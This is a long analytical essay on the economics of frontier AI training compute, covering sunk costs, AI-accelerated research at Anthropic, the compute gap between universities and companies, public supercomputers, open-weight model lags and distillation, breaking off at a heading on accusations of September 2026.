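Spending on a final training run is sunk in Sutton's sense. The chip time and electricity can't be recovered, and the weights lose most of their commercial value once a competitor releases something better. Failed experiments are worth even less. Spending on data centres is easier to recover, because their owners can use the chips to serve customers or rent them out. SpaceXAI has the largest known AI data centre, with the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and its competitor Anthropic is among those that have agreed to buy its compute. Much of the money in the commitments is therefore not sunk, at least while chips are scarce. In a slump it might be, since new chips improve so fast that an old one should lose about a third of its value every year.

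Small improvements in a model's accuracy can matter a great deal in long tasks. If a programming job takes 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time does so 61% of the time. Buyers seem to pay more for better models. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, although distrust and limits on access must account for some of that. Price matters too. Price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

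The theory fits worst in its assumption that each extra sale costs little. Copying weights costs nothing, as copying an operating system did, but the model has to be run for every answer, and larger models and longer reasoning cost more to run. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on running models and $4.1 billion on research. If twice as many customers had used the models in the same way, the total would have risen by 40%, whereas in a pure software business it would hardly have risen. A cheaper, weaker model can therefore keep some customers, however much its rivals spend on training.

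In 1965 a laboratory and an accounting department needed different machines, and DEC's business depended on that difference. The same general model now writes programs, summarises contracts and answers physics questions, so money spent on improving it attracts nearly every kind of buyer at once. Of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion came from businesses that pay by use, in trades as different as software and accounting. A hospital that needs to keep its records on its own computers, or a researcher who needs to alter the weights, may instead use a model that anyone can download, but these groups spend far less than the general market.

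Three of the conditions hold reasonably well, and the cost of running models weakens the fourth. Sutton's theory also predicts that spending will rise with the market while the number of leading firms does not. OpenAI's spending fits this prediction. Its annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion between August 2025 and August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), and its compute spending has also been growing about threefold a year. Anthropic fits less neatly. Its compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was over four times that of a year earlier, but its revenue was thirteen times as high, so compute fell from about 170% of revenue to 57%. Investors had paid for the models before revenue could cover them. Google and Meta can draw on advertising, but smaller groups usually have neither source of money. The theory in its simple form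 ignores these differences in funding.

### Comparisons with the mainframe era

In a June 2025 talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared the current state of large language models to computing in the 1960s. The models are expensive to run, so companies keep them in central data centres and users share them over a network, as they did with time-sharing. Karpathy thought that personal computing for these models had not happened yet because it did not make economic sense, though he saw early signs of it on small desktop machines. He also compared the AI laboratories to electricity companies, which spend heavily on construction and then charge for metered use. Promoters of the "computer utility" had made the same comparison sixty years earlier.

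The analogy works well for running models. A chip must read a model's weights from memory to produce each word, and one reading can serve dozens of users whose requests the chip handles together. Someone who runs the model alone pays for the whole reading. Unlike Grosch's law, this saving from sharing does not depend on how manufacturers set their prices.

The comparison with mainframes is weaker for training. Thousands of organisations bought mainframes, and IBM's closest equivalent to a frontier training run was the development of System/360, which customers never had to pay for all at once. The comparison between small machines and small models is also weak. A PDP-8 could control an experiment, which a mainframe was unsuited to, whereas a small language model mostly does the same things as a large one, but less well.

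Customers are also less tied to their supplier than IBM's were. A firm writes its instructions to a model largely in ordinary English and can use most of them with another company's model after modest changes. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, partly disagrees, because a firm that has adapted its data, workflows, security procedures and staff to one provider may find it expensive to move. He describes a cumulative advantage in which compute produces better models, these attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. This is an increasing return of the kind Arthur modelled, but it works through the seller's budget rather than the customers' old programs. Marciniak's article reviews other people's work and measures neither effect. The filing's warning about customers who can leave suggests that the cycle could also reverse, with lost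 customers reducing the revenue available for compute.

### The case against scale

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argues against relying on ever larger runs. Scaling laws predict the loss from the main training run but are a much weaker guide to whether a model is useful for a task. Many of a network's weights are redundant. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones from a year or two before, and a growing share of progress comes from steps outside the main run, such as cleaner data or letting a model use tools, which take relatively little compute. Laboratories have spent heavily on larger runs because the results were the easiest to predict, while universities have wrongly concluded that they cannot contribute.

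The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that had come out a year earlier with 22 times as many weights. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion word fragments, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so the difference in training compute was only about fivefold. That is still a large reduction, but Meta achieved it with an enormous research budget and could use the same methods in its bigger models. Llama 3's larger versions were much better than the small one.

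Hooker is right that a given ability keeps getting cheaper, which helps anyone content to be a little behind. But the leaders can still gain from size. At any one moment the larger model has usually been the better one, and the wider gains she describes come from experiments, which also need compute.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI laboratories now use their strongest models, some of them unreleased, to write code and run experiments for the next ones. IBM never had this advantage with System/360, because engineers designed System/370 themselves and used computers only as tools. If using models this way speeds up research, a laboratory with better models and more compute will improve faster than the rest.

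METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

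The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the scores also come mostly from tasks with clear right answers, and it is uncertain how far they carry over to messier work.

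METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at two years of progress in one, measured against the pace from 2018 to 2024. 吕 reports that the company warned in its 2 November filing that it might soon reach this threshold, judging by internal estimates and the models it expects, but had not determined that any existing model met it. The company amended the filing again on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current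 models.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, so a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more. That extra compute produces some of the progress that METR credits to AI. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Once he allows for the growth in compute, AI's share falls below half.

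The same formula suggests that if AI tools let researchers do four times as much work, a group whose compute stays the same would progress 2.1 times as fast, while a laboratory that also quadruples its research compute would progress four times as fast. Both gain, but the gap between them grows. The exponents are rough, and Tadepalli says that his main result does not depend on this particular equation. Small groups would be better off if the exponent on compute were much lower than 0.45, since they can rent nearly the same AI assistants as everyone else.

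Other AI developers can see very little of the evidence, whereas IBM's rivals could buy a System/370 and take it apart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that knowing how to use AI in research is worth protecting.

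## University research groups: what limited computing power prevents

University researchers trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in 2012, and until 2014 universities produced more notable machine learning models than companies did. In 2023 companies produced 51 such models and universities 15, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024). Epoch AI identified no notable models from universities in 2024. Researchers call the gap in computing power between large companies and other research groups the compute divide. Counts of large models show the divide clearly, but its effect on the rest of research is harder to measure, and the studies that have tried disagree.

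### What academic researchers can use

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academics in April 2024 what hardware they could use for one experiment, and reported the results in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). Allen and Taufer's figure of four GPUs comes from this survey. It ran for three weeks, was shared by word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, and drew 50 replies from 35 institutions, mostly from doctoral students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use 8 to 16. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chips. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU, much as users of computer centres in 1965 waited for their punched-card jobs. Another, at an American liberal arts college, had no shared cluster, only four gaming cards in a desktop computer.

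Few academics rent GPUs instead, and 85% of respondents had no budget for it. A machine with eight A100s, the previous generation of data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. A university that can keep such a machine busy saves money by buying it.

Fifty volunteers are a small sample, and people with complaints about GPUs may be more likely to answer a survey about them. But a much larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found the same number. It covered 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few papers used thousands.

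In the week that Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100 GPUs, Meta announced plans for 350,000, according to Stanford HAI.

### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academic hardware would take to train existing models from scratch. For each model, they found how much data would fit in the GPUs' memory at once, timed a few training steps and multiplied by the number of steps in the original run. They tried nearly 3,000 combinations of settings, including some that split a model's data across several GPUs and others that saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later.

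Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best settings, which is about a third of the original GPU time.

The table gives their timings for the Pythia family. The middle column adds a hypothetical experiment that compares five orderings of the training text, with three runs of each to separate a real effect from chance.

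| Weights in the model | One run on four A100s | Fifteen runs on four A100s | One run on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 45 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 12 days | 180 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 270 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | about 3 years | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 7 years | 32 days |

First authors surveyed by Hao and colleagues reported a median project length of 123 days. With four A100s, the whole experiment fits within that time only for the smallest model in the table. Real runs would take somewhat longer, because the estimates don't allow for crashes or interruptions.

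Even the bottom right-hand entry, eight H100s working for 32 days, amounts to only roughly 9 × 10²¹ operations. Grok 4's training, a frontier run, took more than 50,000 times as many.

### The shift of large models to companies

Universities produced around 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), which covers about 650 notable models. By 2022 companies working alone produced about 81% of them. The paper counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time, so the general growth of compute cannot by itself explain the shift. It leaves out models that were notable only because many people used them, since including them would have favoured companies.

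A second part of the study covered ordinary research. The team counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "expensive" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications across 25 topics from 2012 to 2021. Where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%, and in language modelling it fell by 2.76%. This is consistent with rising compute needs pushing academics out, but companies may instead have moved into topics that were becoming profitable and brought their hardware with them. The word list is also crude, because a paper can mention "scale" or "memory" without using much computing power.

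Besiroglu and colleagues worry most that outsiders cannot easily check models they could never have trained themselves. In a sample of 94 papers presenting new models, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that all-company teams were about 32 percentage points less likely than academic teams to publish their code. Because the sample is small, the true difference could be much larger or close to zero.

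### Whether more compute earns more citations

If limited compute badly damaged academic work, papers that used more compute should do much better. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, and a stronger one when they measured the GPUs' total speed. They also compared papers accepted at one conference with 613 that were rejected or withdrawn. These had used less compute on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Their conclusion that abundant compute makes publication in top venues more likely therefore goes further than their evidence.

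Their data also have a large gap, because only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs the authors had used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the one the first author gave them. In 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments that did not appear in it.

In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. For the 5,360 papers that named both the type and the number of GPUs, they calculated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's top speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90% of the total but received only 27 to 32% of the citations.

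Among papers of the same year, conference, topic and team size, those that used ten times the computing power ranked 3.5 points higher in citations, for example between the 53rd and 54th percentiles instead of at the 50th. Adding computing power to the statistical model raised the share of variation in rank that the model explained by less than half a percentage point. With a different index for ranking papers, the difference was 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

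Computing power may matter more for rare successes than these averages suggest. About 14.5% of the papers that used the most computing power were among the most cited 10%, compared with 9.1% of the rest. In a model of raw citation counts, which a few famous papers dominate, ten times the computing power was associated with 61% more expected citations.

The study measures what hardware a paper names, which is a poor guide to how much the authors used it, since eight GPUs might have run for an hour or for three months. Authors who paid to use a company's model over the internet may have relied on enormous computing power and reported none. Few of the papers came near frontier scale. Only about 12% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine GPUs or more, so the results are weak evidence of what a university could do with 10,000.

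### The survey in which talent and data came first

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked researchers what held them back. They compiled lists of about 27,000 people who had published AI papers and 3,900 company researchers in the United States, and received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. If everyone on the lists was invited, under 2% answered.

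Of those who did, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Researchers had dropped projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never turned down a project because of compute. Academics were no more worried about future access to compute than company researchers were.

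Academics also reported using about as many GPU-hours as company researchers, although Besiroglu and colleagues found that papers with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful. Both findings can be right, because a GPU-hour is one hour on any chip, and an A100 does more than four times as much arithmetic in an hour as an RTX 3090 gaming card. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have had slower chips.

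Gelles and colleagues collected most of the survey replies in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in the field worked on very large models. By Hao and colleagues' count, papers on foundation models made up 2% of those at the eight conferences that year and 35% in 2024. The respondents who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, academics above all, and their kind of work has since become much more common.

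### Work that nobody attempted

Researchers choose their questions partly by how much compute they can get, so a shortage can limit research without most researchers feeling limited. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The team suggests that people sort themselves into work that needs a lot of compute and work that needs little.

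In the experiment with fifteen runs, a group with four A100s would probably use the model with 160 million weights and finish in six weeks. It could truthfully report in a survey that it had never abandoned a project for lack of compute, and its paper might be well cited. But if the order of the training text matters only in models with several billion weights, the group would conclude that order makes no difference, and neither the survey nor the citation count would show the mistake.

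Studies of published papers also have a subtler bias, which makes compute look less useful than it was to the people submitting papers. Suppose reviewers accept a paper when its marks for idea and experiments add up to at least 12. A group that gets 4 for experiments because of its limited hardware needs an idea worth 8, while a group that gets 8 because of its large cluster needs an idea worth only 4. Accepted papers from the group with little hardware therefore have better ideas on average, and good ideas attract citations. Nobody knows how large this effect is at the conferences that Chen and colleagues studied.

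Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of how the gap in computing power can delay research. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and many people credited its success to a training method called contrastive learning. Controlled experiments by a team at Google later showed that the method contributed less than people had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay at three years and argue that the field settled on one approach too early because few groups had the computing power to test the alternatives.

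Limited access to compute may also be partly responsible for the shortage of talent in universities. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2020, compared with about half in 2011, according to Stanford HAI. Pay must account for much of this, since a research scientist at a company such as Meta earned about three times as much as an average American computer science professor. But in the Georgetown survey, heavy users of compute were more likely than others to call access to compute an important reason for leaving academia.

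A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got time on a large shared machine with those who narrowly missed it, but none of these studies did this. Both groups would have wanted to do work that needed a lot of computing, so the difference in what they later published would come mostly from the compute.

### What small groups can and cannot do

Much useful research is still within reach of a group with a few GPUs.

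- Evaluation means testing what a finished model can do and where it fails. A group can do this over the internet, paying for each use, and needs no GPU. The company may change or withdraw the model, however, and then nobody can repeat the test.
- Theory needs little hardware, and sometimes none.
- Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside. It needs the weights, so outsiders mostly study models that anyone can download. Of the academics who answered Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% used GPUs to analyse models.
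- Training small models and adapting existing ones are the commonest uses of academic GPUs, along with running finished models. Only 17% of the respondents trained language or image models from scratch, and those had fewer than a billion weights.
- Renting helps with an occasional large job. Amazon's five-year price works out at about $1.86 per GPU-hour, so training the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia once on A100s would cost about $27,000, and more on a short contract. Fifteen runs would cost over $400,000.

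No university can train a frontier model or reproduce one. Reproducing one would require the company's data and methods as well as its compute, and companies rarely publish their data or methods. Outsiders therefore cannot train a second model with one thing changed to test a company's explanation of its model's behavior. They also cannot find out whether a result from a small model holds in the largest ones unless a company tells them.

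### Public machines in late 2026

Governments have tried to narrow the gap with shared machines. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government and university computers, along with hardware and services donated by more than 25 private partners. According to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a Californian university's user guide from UCR Research Computing, a group can apply to run jobs on hundreds of GPUs or for credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The pilot has supported over 800 research projects.

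CSET, the Georgetown centre that ran the 2022 survey, estimated that the computers in the early pilot were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. NAIRR projects received only part of their time, about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in all. Training Grok 4 took more than 150 times as many. The cloud company Voltage Park later gave a million H100-hours, enough to train the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia about 160 times or to do 1/350 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

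The largest American academic computer is Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin. Its first 4,000 GPUs, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, were running by July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), and a second phase will follow. UT Austin (2025) says it has the most AI computing power in academia, but most of its GPUs are in Horizon, which NSF funds and researchers across the country will share.

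Europe has larger shared machines. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The European Union and Germany each paid half the cost. Swiss universities share about 10,000 such chips on a machine called Alps. Britain's largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, also opened in 2025 and has about 5,400. The British government has promised to increase the country's public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030.

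The table shows how long each machine would need to repeat Grok 4's training if it ran nothing else and lost no time coordinating its chips.

| Machine | Rough equivalent in H100s | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Four A100s, a typical academic's share | 1.6 | 25,000 years |
| University of Utah's AI machine | 264 | 150 years |
| All computers in the early NAIRR pilot | 5,000 | 8 years |
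| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 7 years |
| Horizon, first phase | 10,000 | 4 years |
| Alps | 10,000 | 4 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 months |
| SpaceXAI's largest data centre | 1.5 million | 10 days |

The figure for Horizon is based on the assumption that each of its GPUs does the work of two and a half H100s. Hundreds of projects share each public machine, so no machine could be devoted to one model for four years.

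Shared machines can still do work that no single university could. In 2025 a Swiss group used Alps to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion word fragments. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. This is roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's total but some 700 times what eight H100s can do in a month. A country that gives one project a large part of its best machine can therefore train a model a few years behind the frontier.

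The United States has put less money into NAIRR than its supporters wanted. Gelles and colleagues cite proposals worth $2.25 billion, and in 2025 Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale version, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is now making it permanent. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, but the award does not pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate NSF programme, announced in August, will spend $100 million on state and regional computing hubs. Anthropic spent about the same amount each day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

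### Who gets the shared compute

The gap between universities may matter as much to a small group as the gap between universities and companies. In an essay that draws on other people's data, Allen and Taufer argue that access to money and machines is becoming more concentrated. Research spending at the best-funded tenth of American computing departments rose from at least $28.5 million to at least $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, though its total funding held steady.

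Shared machines have not removed this difference. Universities in the top American research category, R1, accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and about three quarters of the computing time. The shares may partly reflect where the researchers who need such machines work, and Allen and Taufer do not adjust for that.

German universities have a similar mixture. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026), a study of 102 institutions, found that 63 ran at least one computing cluster of their own. Of the 87 clusters, ten were open only to particular research groups, twelve required a peer-reviewed proposal, and nine required only a simple request.

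Applying for compute also takes time, and small institutions have the least to spare. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million programme for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A university with grant-writing staff and existing partners could respond much more easily than a lecturer with a full teaching load. Allen and Taufer describe a cycle in which universities with more support win more grants, and the grants pay for more support. This is a form of increasing returns, though they pose it as a question for the field and have not measured it.

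ACCESS, through which NSF gives out time on university supercomputers, has done more than any other programme to spread access. It approves small requests quickly, so a first project does not need a long proposal, and it has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its funding award ends in 2027.

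## Open-weight models, distillation and distributed training: routes for smaller groups

A research group that cannot get enough time on a public machine may avoid paying for a large training run. It can download an open-weight model, which anyone may run and adapt. It can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Or it can pool computers with other groups to train one model over the internet.

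DEC grew by selling first to laboratories, whose orders paid for the machines it later sold to business departments. A laboratory with a PDP-8 decided for itself what to run. A modern equivalent for smaller groups would need its own paying users and would need to leave each group free to choose its questions.

### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model, one that outsiders can use only through its developer, first reached the same test score. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of ability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early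 2026 trailed by an average of four months and 8 points.

Other estimates run from three months to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several from the institute itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a model from DeepSeek. Britain's AI Security Institute compared skills at breaking into computer systems for UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *How far behind are open models?* pools results from 17 tests. The newest figures, from 3 December, are those of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

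| Estimate by | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, range of skills | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, breaking into computers | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, breaking into computers | 6 to 7 months |
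| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with published questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can tune a model to public questions, either deliberately or by letting them slip into the training text. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, revised its index so that 60% of it used secret questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open models widened from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46. The new index also has harder tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole change, but the result is consistent with the 17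 tests. Three or four months is therefore probably too low an estimate of how far open models lag, and six to eight is a safer guess for unfamiliar work.

A small group also needs hardware that can hold the model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four 80-gigabyte A100s hold only 320 gigabytes, so a typical academic's four GPUs cannot run it without slow workarounds. Smaller open models do fit. According to Epoch AI, models that ran on a gaming card in August 2025 matched what the best models had achieved a year or less before.

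### Who uses open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published an investigation of American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. They write in the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that firms choose these models for their price, ease of adaptation and performance close to that of leading American systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

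The investigators looked closely at three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

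Anysphere's position resembles that of the OEMs that put DEC's minicomputers inside their own products, but those OEMs paid DEC for every computer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The developers earn money by running models for other customers, but the chairmen say that the leading ones make heavy losses, which state investment funds and subsidised compute help to cover. So open-weight models serve people whom closed models serve badly, such as firms that want to keep data on their own servers, but these users contribute little to the next model, and indirect entry depended on that contribution.

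The chairmen expect the firms to become locked in. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer changes the terms, although the user loses access to the next version. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

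Both sides have a stake in this argument. The chairmen want public support for American open-weight models. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who say the inquiry serves a political agenda and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The chairmen also propose to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work. If Congress agreed, American university groups with federal contracts might have to give up the strongest models they can download.

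### What DeepSeek-V3's price leaves out

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. Many people took this as proof that a small company could now build a leading model. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours of the final run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run took about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

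The run was cheap partly because of the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has many specialised parts, and each word fragment passes through only a few of them, so the model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per fragment. Training on 14.8 trillion fragments took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per fragment for each weight used. Using every weight for every fragment would have taken 18 times as many.

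The same report states that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, its algorithms and its data. A rental price for one run also leaves out:

- salaries;
- the purchase of the computers (2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost about $61 million);
- the cost of running the model for users;
- the later training that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1.

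The figure DeepSeek published is roughly what it would cost to repeat the final training run with the finished recipe, the data and a rented cluster. Nobody outside the company knows the total cost including experiments. If DeepSeek had spent four times as much on experiments as on the final run, the two together would have cost about $28 million.

Later Chinese models follow the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 five months earlier with perhaps eleven times as much compute. Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 147.4, though Epoch AI considers it inefficient for its size.

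Kimi K2.5's final training run was about as large as the Swiss group's run for Apertus on a public supercomputer, so a national project can evidently afford a run of this size. The experiments needed to plan such a run well are harder to afford. Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Z.ai show that companies close behind the leaders still spend much more on these experiments than on final runs.

### How distillation works

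To distil a model, a group writes many questions and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers word by word. In the older, stricter sense of distillation, the student also learns the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next word, but companies that sell access to a model mostly don't release those probabilities.

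Distillation needs little text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 took around 4 billion tokens (word fragments), less than a three-thousandth of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that much output would cost $40,000. Training a student model with 32 billion weights on it once takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly three days on eight H100 GPUs. A well-equipped university group could do both.

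DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the results show how much performance drops as the student model gets smaller. GPQA, in the last column, is a set of hard four-choice science questions, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Working weights | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
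| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The amount of compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. On one set of mathematics problems, the models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models trained with hundreds of times more compute, while on GPQA the saving was only several-fold. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes compute several times more effective across a broad range of skills, though probably not ten times.

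In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation had the same effect as quadrupling a laboratory's compute, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as though it had two fifths, which is much closer but still behind. Epoch AI also doubts that such companies could catch up by inventing better methods or copying the leaders' published ones, because the leaders can hire the same kind of people, run more experiments and copy in return.

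Distillation trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model, so somebody has to build the teacher first. The leading developer keeps improving its models while the student trains, which might take three months. The student can surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning, but that requires its own compute and test problems. The leader can also decline to sell its best model, which prevents others from buying its answers. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release in 2026 because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

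### The accusations of September 2026

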